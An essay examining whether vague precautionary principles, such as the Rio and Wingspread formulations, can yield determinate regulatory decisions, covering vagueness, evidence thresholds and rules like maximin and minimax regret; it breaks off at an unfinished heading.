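# Whether vague precautionary principles can yield determinate decisions when applied as rules

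## What is a precautionary principle, and what would a determinate decision be?

A precautionary principle is a norm that calls for, or permits, action against a serious threat before scientists have established the harm. The proverb "better safe than sorry" expresses roughly the same thought. The idea has been used mostly in environmental law. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues 2002) traces it at least to German legislation of the 1970s. The countries bordering the North Sea adopted a version in 1987 as a guide to regulating pollutants, and many treaties and national laws have since included one. Philosophers have also used it in debates about embryo research, the treatment of animals, artificial intelligence and terrorism (Munthe 2020, *Precautionary Principle*).

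The appeal of a precautionary principle comes largely from past mistakes. Regulators long disregarded the suspicion that asbestos causes lung disease because nobody had proved the causal link. By the time the link was proved, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. A precautionary principle is supposed to stop people from waiting that long again.

It is much less clear whether a precautionary principle can also tell regulators what to do. A regulator who accepts the need for precaution must still approve a product, restrict it or refuse it, and critics object that the principle is too vague to settle which. The answer depends a good deal on which of the many precautionary principles one has in mind.

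### Rio and Wingspread

The best-known formulation is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. It also commits states to applying "the precautionary approach" widely, "according to their capabilities".

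The other standard text came from a much smaller meeting in January 1998, when about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists gathered at Wingspread, the headquarters of a foundation in Racine, Wisconsin. Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues (1998) printed the resulting statement in *The Precautionary Principle*. The participants wrote that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken even if some cause ..." lack full scientific proof. They added that the activity's proponent, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. The decision process must be "open, informed and democratic", include the people the activity may affect, and examine the full range of alternatives, including no action.

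Both texts share a basic structure. The philosopher Neil Manson found three parts in every formulation of the principle, and Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, set them out. The harm condition (Manson's "damage condition") specifies how bad the threat must be, the knowledge condition specifies how good the evidence must be, and the remedy is what people must then do. Sandin (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution*, counts four parts because he separates the action from the command, which is how strongly the norm recommends the action. An action may be mandatory or merely permissible. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, goes back to three. In his view, what the principle recommends in a case is a separate question from whether anyone has to follow it there. Comparing Rio with Wingspread requires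 the command as well.

| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Harm condition | serious or irreversible damage | any harm to human health or the environment |
| Knowledge condition | less than full scientific certainty | some causal links not fully established |
| Remedy | cost-effective measures | precautionary measures, with no limit on cost |
| Command | uncertainty is no reason to postpone | measures should follow |

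Wingspread sets a lower threshold for harm than Rio and has no test of cost, so it applies to more cases and can demand more in each. The two differ most in what they tell people to do. Sandin and colleagues call Rio "argumentative", since it restricts the reasons that people may offer in a debate, and Wingspread "prescriptive", since it directs them to act, and they regard this as a difference of kind rather than degree. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone who takes no precautions, and who never cites scientific uncertainty as the excuse, conforms perfectly to Rio. This is fair to the sentence they quote but a little unfair to Principle 15 as a whole, whose opening sentence does tell states to apply the precautionary approach, though the reference to their capabilities leaves them a lot of discretion.

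Many writers call Rio "weak" and Wingspread "strong". *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle in the Risk Management* (Ahteensuu, 2022) shows that these labels conflate at least four contrasts: whether precaution requires scientific evidence of a hazard, who bears the burden of proof, whether precaution is optional or obligatory, and whether costs and benefits count. A norm can be strong on one contrast and weak on another. For example, a law might make precaution obligatory, but only after a cost-benefit test. The labels are therefore a poor guide to how much a principle settles.

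### Action, evidence and procedure

Only some precautionary principles are meant to select an action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sorts them by function. Action-guiding principles specify which action to take in given circumstances. Epistemic principles concern what decision-makers should believe, or provisionally assume, while their evidence is incomplete. Toxicologists follow a principle of this sort when they take a dose that proved acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to estimate an acceptable dose for people. Procedural principles govern how people reach a decision, for instance who must prove what and who gets a hearing. Wingspread is partly action-guiding and partly procedural.

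Steel takes the most basic precautionary idea to be that nobody should treat uncertainty as grounds for doing nothing about a serious threat to the environment. In his example, that idea cannot settle whether the limit for arsenic in drinking water should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion. It excludes methods of deciding that scientific doubt would paralyse, but a regulator needs a further rule to arrive at a number. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, uses the term "decision rule" for a rule that selects one specific action among several. It would be unfair to fault a procedural principle such as Steel's for failing to do this.

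A rule fixes a consequence whenever stated conditions hold, whereas a principle counts for or against an option, and somebody has to interpret or weigh it before reaching a verdict. The Delaney Amendment, an American law on food additives, is a rule: it prohibits every additive that causes cancer, including those that raise the risk only by a tiny fraction. "Take possible cancer risks seriously" would be a principle, and an official could follow it fully and still approve an additive with large benefits. Whether a norm is a rule or a principle does not depend on its name. Steel would call "If an activity might possibly lead to irreversible harm, ban it" a version of the precautionary principle, meaning a statement that fills in all three parts, but it has the form of a rule.

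### What counts as a determinate decision

Suppose a manufacturer asks a regulator to approve a new flame retardant for use in sofas. In the only available study, young rats that swallowed large doses learned more slowly and never recovered. Nobody has studied children. The regulator can approve the chemical, approve it for aircraft seats only, or refuse it. The decision is determinate if the norm the regulator applies selects exactly one of these options.

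A norm may instead leave several options. The philosopher Martin Peterson has proposed a precautionary principle that filters out any act with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level. If only full approval carries such a probability, refusal and the aircraft-seat licence are both admissible, meaning that the rule does not exclude them. Peterson's filter gives no way to choose between them. This need not be a defect, since it is useful for a regulator to know that two options are acceptable and one is not.

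A norm may also rule out every option. Sofas without the retardant might catch fire more often. If a fatal house fire falls below Peterson's fixed level, the norm also rules out refusal and the aircraft-seat licence, since both keep the chemical out of homes, and the regulator has no options left.

A norm may also contradict itself by requiring and forbidding the same step. Sandin describes regulators who replace a chemical that may damage nerves with a substitute that is less harmful to nerves but more likely to cause cancer. If their norm requires precaution against every serious threat, it requires the replacement because of the risk to nerves and forbids it because of the cancer risk.

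A determinate verdict can be a bad one. The rule "Choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet" always selects exactly one option, but it would be a bad rule for regulating chemicals. Maximin, a more respectable rule, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it prefers an option worth either 7 or 6 to one worth either 15 or 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these figures to show how excessive maximin's caution can be, since the preference stays the same even if the outcome worth 5 has only a one in a hundred chance of occurring.

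### Four ways to end up without a verdict

Suppose the law requires the regulator to take precautions wherever some evidence indicates that a chemical may cause serious harm. The regulator can still fail to reach a verdict on the flame retardant for four reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. For example, a definition can clarify a vague word but cannot supply a missing measurement.

One source of trouble is vague wording. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, where it is unclear, even to someone who knows all the facts, whether the word applies. "Serious" is vague in this sense. If the regulator learned that the exact effect on children was a permanent loss of one point on a hundred-point memory test, some people would call that serious harm and others would not. More toxicology would not settle the disagreement, because both groups already accept the same facts about the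 effect.

The regulator might replace the vague wording with a more definite version of the principle, but such versions can conflict. Steel gives two examples. One bans any activity that might possibly lead to irreversible harm. The other says that if there is some scientific evidence that an activity will lead to irreversible harm, it should be replaced with an alternative where that is feasible. If the rat study counts as some evidence and there is no workable alternative to the retardant, the first version forbids the chemical and the second does not. Both are clear enough on these facts, but the bare instruction to be precautionary does not favour either. Steel makes the same complaint about identifying the precautionary principle with both maximin and minimax regret (which minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best result one could have had), because the two rules often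 disagree and one principle cannot be identical to both.

Missing facts can also prevent a decision. Suppose the regulator adopts a single, precise version of the principle: refuse the retardant if it would permanently injure more than one child in 100,000. The regulator still can't decide, because nobody knows how much of the chemical escapes from a sofa into household dust, or whether children react to it as rats do.

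Decision theorists distinguish between risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but not their exact probabilities. Under ignorance, the decision-maker does not know all the possible outcomes, as when a chemical may have effects that no one has thought to test for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "ignorance" sometimes means having no information about probabilities. "Uncertainty" in everyday talk about precaution is also broader than the technical term, and Sandin counts all three conditions as possible occasions for precaution. A regulator can apply maximin without knowing any probabilities, because it needs only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst. The one-in-100,000 rule gives no answer without at least a rough estimate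 of probability.

The last difficulty is that the precautionary norm can conflict with the regulator's other norms, even when the estimates are in and it plainly selects refusal. Principle 15 is one of 27 principles in the Rio Declaration, and under Principle 12 trade measures with an environmental purpose should not amount to "a disguised restriction on international trade". If the new retardant comes from abroad, while domestic firms go on selling older retardants with no better record, a refusal looks suspicious. Ahteensuu observes that it may be difficult or even impossible to prove that a precaution is not such a disguise. The precautionary norm has yielded exactly one verdict here, so the problem is a conflict with another norm rather than a self-contradiction. Defenders of principlism, the view that moral problems call for several general principles none of which always overrides the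 others, regard such conflict as normal in moral decisions. The regulator must then judge which norm carries more weight in the case of this retardant, and the precautionary principle provides no way to weigh them.

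## Which parts of a precautionary principle are vague, and does that stop it guiding action?

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration depends on four vague expressions: "serious", "irreversible", "full scientific certainty" and "cost-effective". Each clearly applies in some cases and clearly doesn't in others, with borderline cases in between.

In 2006, Justice Preston of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court listed factors that bear on whether a threat is serious or irreversible. The case was an appeal against a local council's refusal to let the phone company Telstra put two antennas on the roof of a club in a Sydney suburb, after residents objected to the radiation. *Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006) summarises the factors, which include the area at risk, the size and duration of the effects, and the time and expense of undoing them.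 The list gives officials factors to consider, but it sets no level at which damage becomes serious. The court didn't need one to decide Telstra's case, because it accepted expert evidence that the antennas could not conceivably harm anyone's health, so the precautionary principle did not apply.

It is harder to say whether a single coal mine poses a threat of serious damage. *Gray v Minister for Planning and Others*, a 2006 case in the New South Wales Land and Environment Court, concerned the environmental assessment of a new thermal coal mine, including its greenhouse gas impacts. Climate change is serious damage on almost any account, but one mine contributes only a tiny part of it. Someone who knew exactly how much the mine would contribute could still be unsure whether that makes it a threat of serious damage.

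"Irreversible" also comes in degrees. Extinction is irreversible, and an algal bloom that clears within a month is not. A felled forest that would take 300 years to grow back falls in between.

"Full scientific certainty" is easy to interpret, since hardly any claim about a new chemical reaches it. It is harder to say how little evidence is enough to justify precautions. Turner and Hartzell point out that people long believed that forest fires always harm the environment, and ecologists now think otherwise, so a mere impression of danger is not a good enough reason to act. Sandin and colleagues suggest that a law might require "scientifically supported strong suspicions". But if two good studies find that a flame retardant slows learning in rats and two equally good studies find no effect, it is unclear whether they support a strong suspicion, even to someone who has read all four.

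Turner and Hartzell call "cost-effective" a "fudge word". Economists usually use the term for the cheapest way of reaching a given target, but Principle 15 sets no target. Suppose a coating would keep most of the retardant inside the sofa. Part of the regulator's problem is that nobody knows how much harm the escaping dust does. But even a regulator who learned that the coating prevents one mild learning problem for every $200,000 spent might not know whether to call it cost-effective.

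### Turner and Hartzell's repairs

Turner and Hartzell tried to remove the vagueness. They took the Wingspread statement and repaired it one fault at a time.

The Wingspread statement does not say who must take precautions. One interpretation assigns the duty to whoever carries out or contributes to the risky activity, but "contributes" is vague. It is unclear, for example, whether shoppers contribute to genetic modification when they buy unlabelled modified food. "Threat of harm" is also vague. If the slightest indication of harm is enough, the principle applies to every risky activity. If it requires more evidence, someone must specify how much, and a very demanding standard would exclude the uncertain cases the principle was meant to cover.

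Turner and Hartzell had the most trouble specifying what the principle requires people to do. A "precautionary measure" might mean abandoning the activity, making harm less likely, limiting the damage or repairing it afterwards. They tried requiring whatever measures the people responsible judge most effective. But the less evidence the principle needs before it applies, the less those people know about what works. This version also had no upper limit, since some further precaution is nearly always available. Their last version therefore required the most cost-effective measures, but they could not see how anyone would identify those without the kind of cost-benefit analysis that the principle was meant to avoid.

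They found no way to make the principle less vague without making it less plausible, and they suspected that its plausibility depends on its vagueness. This suspicion has some merit. Most people can agree to "take precautions against threats of harm" because each can assume a level of caution that already seems sensible, which an exact version would not let them do.

The evidence is limited, though, since it comes mainly from a handful of revisions to one formulation. Several of the faults are also not vagueness. Wingspread omits who pays, and ignorance about which measures work is a lack of facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a clearer principle need not preserve every idea that people associate with the old one. Hartzell, writing later as Hartzell-Nichols, proposed a principle for catastrophic threats only, with eight conditions for applying it. Her principle is more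 precise but less general, whereas the 2004 revisions had mostly tried to stay general.

Turner and Hartzell allow that a vague principle can serve as a rallying symbol for people who care about the environment and distrust cost-benefit analysis. *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms* (Ahteensuu 2007) cites Andrew Jordan and Timothy O'Riordan, who value the vagueness more highly. They think the principle works politically because it is ill-defined, and that its precise meaning emerges when the parties to a particular decision bargain over costs and damage. They also observe that every government can acknowledge the principle, even one that protects the environment badly. This helps get a treaty signed, but it suggests that signing changes little about what a government must do.

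### Must a norm have an answer for every case?

In *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, Peterson (2007) requires a formulation that gives an instruction "for each possible input of qualitative information", such as "serious harm, weak evidence". Until people agree on one, he considers the principle "normatively empty", meaning that it has no implications for what anyone ought to do. He is complaining mainly about advocates who speak of a core idea but put off stating the exact version.

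Precautionary principles can fairly be called vague, but a rule doesn't have to be precise to guide action. Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, discusses a 1917 Ohio case about a law requiring drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. No one could list the reasonable speed for every road, vehicle and kind of weather, but a driver who passes a school at 90 miles an hour plainly breaks the law. Waldron argues that such standards guide people by directing them to work out what conduct suits the circumstances.

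Peterson's own article gives a reason to doubt that vagueness makes a norm empty. His minimal precautionary condition is that if one act is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes would be equally bad, we should prefer the other act. He accepts that the boundary between fatal and non-fatal outcomes may be vague, but argues that the condition is inconsistent with three requirements of rational choice. A condition with no implications could not be inconsistent with anything, so a norm can be vague and still have content.

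A vague precautionary principle can therefore decide clear cases and leave others open. Justice Wheeler, an Australian judge, expressed a similar view in 1997, in a passage quoted in *The precautionary principle, the coast and Temwood Holdings* (Estcourt, 2014). Wheeler held that the principle calls for caution but does not require inaction, and that it usually leaves more than one option open.

How well a vague norm guides people also depends on who applies and enforces it. Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, argues that vague value terms work best where the people who apply them to their own conduct and the officials who enforce them are likely to agree. Drivers and police officers largely agree about speeding past schools. A chemical company and an environmental regulator have much less reason to agree about what counts as serious harm, so "take precautions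 against serious harm" is likely to guide a company less well than "drive at a reasonable speed" guides a driver.

### Two replies to the charge of vagueness

Sandin and colleagues, who in 2002 included Peterson, reply that the precautionary principle is no vaguer in principle than other decision rules. For example, the rule "only perform those risk reductions that are scientifically justified" seems to need just as much interpretation. They admit that this is a weak defence. Showing that a rival rule is equally vague gives no reason to switch to the precautionary principle, and the older rules have court cases and official guidance that partly make up for their loose wording.

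They rely more on the claim that the principle can be made exact if its users fill in the harm condition, the knowledge condition, the remedy and the command. This is true, but it does not show that the vague version guides anyone. "Bring enough food" can be made exact as "bring 12 sandwiches" or "bring 40", but a guest told only to "bring enough food" does not know which. Similarly, one regulator might specify that a single rat study justifies a ban, and another that even a warning label requires studies in humans, so they would treat the same retardant very differently. The vague principle gives some guidance because it excludes some specifications, such as one that demands full proof before any action, but it does not determine which of these two regulators' specifications to use.

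Australian coastal planning shows what elaboration has achieved in practice. Victoria's planning policy requires authorities to plan for a sea level rise of at least 0.8 metres by 2100. The policy lists applying the precautionary principle as a separate strategy, and the principle itself doesn't determine whether the figure should be 0.8 metres, 0.6 or 1.2. Even with the figure set, a tribunal member hearing a 2011 dispute about changes to an approved development still had to decide whether the changes were "acceptable" given the hazards. Estcourt, himself a judge, thinks Australian courts have handled scientific uncertainty flexibly. But he also finds that they have little guidance on what makes a precaution "proportionate", and he sees a case for more specific guidelines. After two decades of cases, Australian courts had said a good deal about when precaution is needed but much less about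 how much to take.

The other common reply is that critics mistake a principle for a rule. Ahteensuu relies on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that other considerations may outweigh a legal principle. If that were a reason to abandon the precautionary principle, Ahteensuu argues, people would have to abandon most of their other principles too. This is a good answer to Peterson's demand for an instruction in every case, but it does less to answer the charge of vagueness, because a vague norm may still be binding and a precise one may be outweighed. The Ohio speed law is vague and binding, for example, while large benefits can outweigh the fairly precise principle that every expected death counts against a project. An official who treats precaution as one reason among several must still judge whether a threat is serious enough for that reason to apply.

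Some defenders of the precautionary principle agree with opponents that it is not sufficient for making decisions. Saunders (2006), in *Precautionary Tools for Reshaping Environmental Policy*, says this and adds that as far as he knows no one claimed it was. The philosopher Hans Jonas came close to claiming it. In a 1984 passage that Turner and Hartzell quote, he said that uncertainty about the future could give rise to a principle yielding "a not uncertain rule for decision-making", which was to give greater heed to prophecies of doom than to those of bliss. Turner and Hartzell point out that he did not say how much greater.

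### A series of slightly smaller harms

Borderline cases also lead to a paradox. Imagine 401 flame retardants, ranked by how many points each would permanently take off a child's score on a hundred-point memory test. Retardant 1 would cost the child 40 points. Each later one would cost a tenth of a point less than the one before, so retardant 401 would cost nothing. Two claims seem hard to deny:

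1. Retardant 1 threatens serious harm.
2. If any retardant in the series threatens serious harm, so does the next, because a tenth of a point cannot make the difference.

Anyone who applies the second claim 400 times must conclude that retardant 401, which is harmless, threatens serious harm. This is the sorites problem, named after the Greek word for a heap, because similar reasoning suggests that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains one removes. The reasoning also works in reverse. If retardant 401 is not a serious threat, and an extra loss of a tenth of a point never makes a threat serious, then a loss of 40 points is not serious either. To be consistent, a regulator who reasons this way must restrict all 401 retardants or none.

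The philosopher Tom Dougherty describes the general pattern in *Vague Value*. A morally relevant factor comes in degrees and has a threshold that matters, but no precise degree seems to mark that threshold. For example, it seems permissible to save a friend instead of a few strangers, but not instead of a great many strangers. Saving the friend instead of thirteen strangers is a borderline case.

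The two best-known theories of vagueness both reject the second claim. Epistemicism holds that there is a sharp line between serious threats and other threats, but that no one can know where it is. For example, retardant 352 might threaten serious harm while retardant 353 does not. A retardant that causes a five-point loss then either is or isn't a serious threat, so the precautionary principle has a correct application to it, even though the regulator cannot know what that is.

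According to supervaluationism, "serious" has many acceptable sharpenings, or ways of making it precise, and a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose any line between two and eight points is acceptable. A loss of 20 points is then serious on every sharpening. A loss of five points is serious on some and not on others, so it is neither true nor false that the loss is serious. The second claim is false, because every sharpening draws a line somewhere, though not all in the same place. On this view, the regulator with the five-point retardant is not overlooking anything, because the meaning of "serious" leaves the case open. MacFarlane's *Vagueness as Indecision* offers a more practical account, on which vagueness is literally indecision about where to draw lines.

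These theories differ on whether the regulator could be making a mistake, but none gives the regulator a usable verdict. Silk, in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, argues more generally that the choice between such theories matters less to legal practice than people often think. Many hold that officials may decide a truly indeterminate case either way. Asgeirsson, in *A Puzzle About Vagueness, Reasons, and Judicial Discretion*, argues that this view is harder to reconcile with the idea that all reasons for action are knowable than it looks.

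Vague terms do not make every application of the principle uncertain. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that vague language makes some of the law's requirements indeterminate and leaves others determinate, although he also thinks, more tentatively, that the indeterminate part is not trivial. A regulator might err on the side of caution and treat every harm of doubtful seriousness as serious. But "doubtful" has borderline cases too, so someone eventually has to stipulate a line.

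### How much evidence is enough?

The knowledge condition also leaves open whether the amount of evidence it requires should depend on how bad the harm would be. Carter and Peterson argue in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* that either answer creates problems.

Suppose there is some evidence that an experimental nuclear reactor will melt down. In one version, a meltdown would kill ten people, and in the other, ten billion. A fixed standard would require equally strong evidence in both cases, which seems wrong, since weaker evidence should be enough to stop the reactor that could kill ten billion. But if the standard varies with the stakes, someone must decide whose view of the stakes counts. The extinction of an Alaskan salmon species might be a severe loss to an environmental regulator and a minor one to a construction company. If one person's alarm is enough to lower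 the standard, the standard will be low in almost every case. Carter and Peterson also reject giving all interests equal weight. They argue that developers will always understate the damage and environmental agencies will always overstate it, so the average will hardly change with the actual damage.

Steglich-Petersen, in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, replies that every rule that relies on costs and values requires someone to weigh competing interests. He says this is usually done through politics, and once people have decided how bad losing the salmon would be, they don't need to decide separately how much evidence to require. In a rejoinder with the same title as their original paper, Carter and Peterson answer that the difficulty they raised is in formulating the principle, while the one he describes is in applying it. They say "Give any surplus to the most needy"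 is a perfectly clear rule, even if people argue about who is needy.

Steglich-Petersen's argument is stronger. It is hard to believe that developers and regulators would exaggerate so consistently that their average rating was the same for ten deaths as for ten billion. Still, both sides accept that somebody must weigh the competing interests, and the precautionary principle does not do it.

Their other dispute is about negligible risks. Most defenders combine precaution with a de minimis principle, which tells people to ignore sufficiently improbable harms. Carter and Peterson mention certain food additives with a 1 in 19 billion lifetime risk of causing cancer. But an estimate may itself be unreliable. Suppose the estimated probability that a substance will cause cancer is one in a billion, and there is only a 1% chance that this estimate is correct. It would be ridiculous to call the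 risk negligible. But multiplying the two figures gives one in 100 billion, so a less reliable estimate makes the substance appear safer.

Multiplying the 1% by the probability of safety instead gives a figure of about 1% for safety, so low confidence at least lowers that figure, as it should. Carter and Peterson call this ad hoc because they see no reason to prefer one calculation to the other. They also don't think it helps to set a separate threshold for each figure, because a tiny risk would then fail the test when confidence in the estimate fell just short, while a much larger risk passed.

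Steglich-Petersen thinks there is a reason to calculate the probability that an activity is safe, because many formulations, including Wingspread, place the burden of proof on whoever proposes it. The question is then whether the proposer has shown the activity to be safe. Carter and Peterson reply that defenders of precaution might be wrong about the burden of proof. In any case, the burden of proof determines who must supply the information, not how to combine two probabilities.

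They are right about that, but the puzzle comes largely from the multiplication. One in 100 billion is the probability that the estimate is correct and the substance also causes cancer. It leaves out the 99% chance that the estimate is wrong. If *q* is the probability of cancer in that case, the standard calculation is:

probability of cancer = (0.01 × one in a billion) + (0.99 × *q*)

If *q* is one in a thousand, the total is just under one in a thousand, about a million times the original estimate. The probability of safety is one minus that total, so it no longer matters which of the two a regulator calculates. But the regulator still lacks a value for *q*, and both sides come close to acknowledging this. Steglich-Petersen notes that an unreliable estimate raises the overall risk only if one assumes a background danger, and Carter and Peterson answer that most risks that reach public debate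 are not negligible. An exact de minimis threshold can therefore fail to settle a decision, because applying it requires a value for *q* that nobody has.

In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (August 2026), McClelland finds a similar difficulty with the proposal that developers should take low-cost precautions to protect any AI with a significant probability of being sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad. The proposal needs a probability threshold. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who defends this kind of precaution, declines to give a number and speaks of a chance that it would be "irresponsible to ignore", which is vague. McClelland's main objection would apply even to an exact threshold. Researchers disagree about which features indicate consciousness, how to weight them and whether they are evidence of it in a machine, so every estimate has a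 wide margin of error. If the threshold were 10% and the best estimate for some system ran from 2% to 40%, nobody could say with confidence whether that system met it.

A rule could avoid this problem by requiring precautions whenever the top of the range exceeds the threshold. That would settle whether this system requires precautions, but people who disagree about consciousness would also disagree about how wide the range should be. McClelland makes a similar point about proposals to avoid creating any AI whose consciousness is uncertain. Some people confidently rule out consciousness in current language models and others do not, so people disagree even about which cases are uncertain.

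He suggests asking instead whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. If it has none, it is not sentient, and developers can skip the precautions without settling whether it is conscious. If it has them, he thinks a precautionary threshold faces the same problem as before, and he would prefer developers not to build such systems. He admits that it can also be unclear whether a system has these states, since a language model may only have learned from its training data to respond as if it did. But he expects ordinary research to reduce this uncertainty, though not the uncertainty about consciousness.

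## What happens when the principle is written as an exact decision rule?

Some writers have tried to remove the vagueness by replacing the precautionary principle with a formula, such as maximin, minimax regret or Peterson's filter. Officials list their options and the possible outcomes of each, then use the formula to choose an option, so nobody has to interpret the word "serious". None of these formulas needs exact probabilities, so they suit cases in which scientists know what might happen but not how likely it is.

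Maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, needs only a ranking of the outcomes. For example, officials need to know that a dead lake is worse than some sick deer, but they don't need to know how much worse.

Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret, for each way the world might turn out, is the difference between its result and the best result any option would achieve. Officials have to put numerical values on the outcomes to calculate these differences, so a ranking is not enough.

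Peterson's filter removes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than a fixed level, *c*. To apply it, officials have to know which outcomes are possible and which of them are worse than *c*.

### The dying lake

Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, evaluates maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his example of a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Officials can add a large amount of iron acetate or do nothing, and there are three scientific opinions about what would happen:

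1. The iron acetate would save the lake, which will otherwise die.
2. The lake will recover whatever the officials do.
3. The lake will die whatever the officials do.

Everyone agrees that the iron acetate would harm land animals that drink from the lake, though this is less serious than the lake's death. The Encyclopedia scores the lake's death at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5, so together they score −17.

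| Value of the outcome | Opinion 1 | Opinion 2 | Opinion 3 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

(The Encyclopedia prints the first figure as 5, but its own regret figures are right only if it is −5.)

Maximin selects doing nothing, since −12 is better than −17.

To apply minimax regret, officials compare the two options under each opinion. If opinion 1 is right, the best result is −5, and doing nothing falls short of that by 7. If opinion 2 is right, the best result is 0, and adding iron acetate falls short by 5. If opinion 3 is right, the best result is −12, and adding iron acetate falls short by 5.

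| Regret | Opinion 1 | Opinion 2 | Opinion 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Minimax regret therefore selects adding the iron acetate. Both rules give a determinate decision from the same table, and the decisions are opposite.

The result of Peterson's filter depends on *c*. If *c* is −15, the filter removes adding iron acetate, because its −17 is below *c*, and leaves doing nothing. If *c* is −10, it removes both options. If *c* is −20, it removes neither, and officials need another rule to choose between them. In the formula, *c* replaces the vague principle's word "serious", but somebody still has to choose its value. Munthe notes that philosophers disagree about the form and basis of such a threshold.

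Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, adds that setting a threshold for catastrophic outcomes assumes a lot about how well people can measure value. The assumption is fairly modest for one lake. Officials who set *c* at −15 are only deciding that they could tolerate a dead lake, but not a dead lake and sick animals. A national regulator using the same *c* for lakes, medicines and dams would have to put the outcomes of all three on one scale.

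### Small changes to the table

The lake example also shows how much each rule depends on the figures and scenarios that officials put into it. If the harm to the animals scores −7 instead of −5, the ranking of the outcomes stays the same, so maximin still selects doing nothing. But the largest regret from adding iron acetate rises to 7, and the largest regret from doing nothing falls to 5, so minimax regret now selects doing nothing too. Officials who use minimax regret therefore need to know whether the harm to the animals is more or less than half as bad as the death of the lake, and it is hard to see how they would find out.

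Maximin has a different weakness. Suppose the harm to the animals is trivial and scores only −0.1. If opinion 3 is right, adding iron acetate leads to −12.1. This is slightly worse than −12, the worst outcome of doing nothing, so maximin still selects doing nothing. Officials would then let the lake die if opinion 1 is right, because under opinion 3 the treatment would add a trivial harm to a disaster they could not prevent. In general, maximin rejects any precaution that has a downside and might fail to prevent the worst outcome, which is a strange result for a rule meant to express precaution. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, prefer minimax regret partly because it can recommend a precaution that might not work, when leaving it out could do enough damage.

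Dropping a scenario can also reverse the decision. If officials dismiss opinion 3, the worst outcome is −5 for adding iron acetate and −12 for doing nothing, so maximin selects adding it. A filter with *c* at −10 had removed both options but now removes only doing nothing. Hansson concludes that users of maximin must exclude far-fetched scenarios, and that it is hard to find a principled way to decide which ones to exclude.

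He also warns that the result depends on how officials divide up their decisions, since caution in each small decision may add up to a lack of caution overall. Suppose a regulator considers ten pesticides one at a time. The worst outcome of approving any one is a poisoned river, and the worst outcome of refusing it is a slightly smaller harvest, so a regulator who follows maximin refuses all ten. But the worst outcome of refusing all ten might be a famine, which is worse than ten poisoned rivers. If the regulator had treated the ten as one decision, maximin would not have led to refusing them all.

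### Which rule is the precautionary one?

The precautionary principle might be more useful than this suggests if it favoured one of the exact rules. Chisholm and Clarke argued in 1993 that minimax regret suits the principle better than maximin, because it gives some weight to the benefits that people forgo. Hansson thinks the principle favours maximin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that taking precautions means avoiding bad outcomes, and the worst outcomes above all. Adding iron acetate could lead to a worse outcome than doing nothing, so the precautionary choice is to do nothing. He also objects that minimax regret requires more information than maximin.

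Hansson is right about what maximin requires, but his account of precaution is not the only natural one. Someone who sees the dying lake as the threat will regard iron acetate as the precaution, just as a vaccine is a precaution even though it has side effects and may not work. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration seems to fit this view, since scientific disagreement would be no reason to postpone a cost-effective treatment. But the treatment also threatens the animals, and precaution against that threat means leaving the lake alone. Hansson himself insists that precaution must be symmetrical, so officials have to consider the dangers of both acting and not acting, and the general idea of precaution then supports both choices.

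Even the decision to do nothing isn't distinctively cautious. A reckless official who looked only at the best outcome of each option would also do nothing, because the best outcome of doing nothing is 0 and the best outcome of using the iron acetate is −5.

However, officials applying the precautionary principle do not need to choose between the exact rules when those rules agree. Without opinion 3, for instance, maximin and minimax regret both select the iron acetate. The rules can disagree when a precaution has a cost and may not work, as in the full version of the lake example, and such cases are common.

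Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, goes further, arguing that any attempt to turn the precautionary principle into a specific decision rule is bound to fail. This is partly because the candidates he considers conflict with attractive principles of rational choice, and partly because a rule based only on possible disasters would block almost everything. He would rather understand precaution as robustness, meaning that officials who allow a hazard have been careful enough if several models with different structures all indicate that it is negligible. At the lake, where scientific opinions conflict, this standard would keep officials from assuming that all will be well, but it would not by itself settle whether to add the iron acetate.

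*There is no core to precaution* also denies that any one decision rule captures precaution, and cites the varied precautionary practices in navigation. This is plausible as a claim about precaution as a whole, but an exact rule could still cover part of it, and Stephen Gardiner has proposed such a rule.

### Gardiner's core principle

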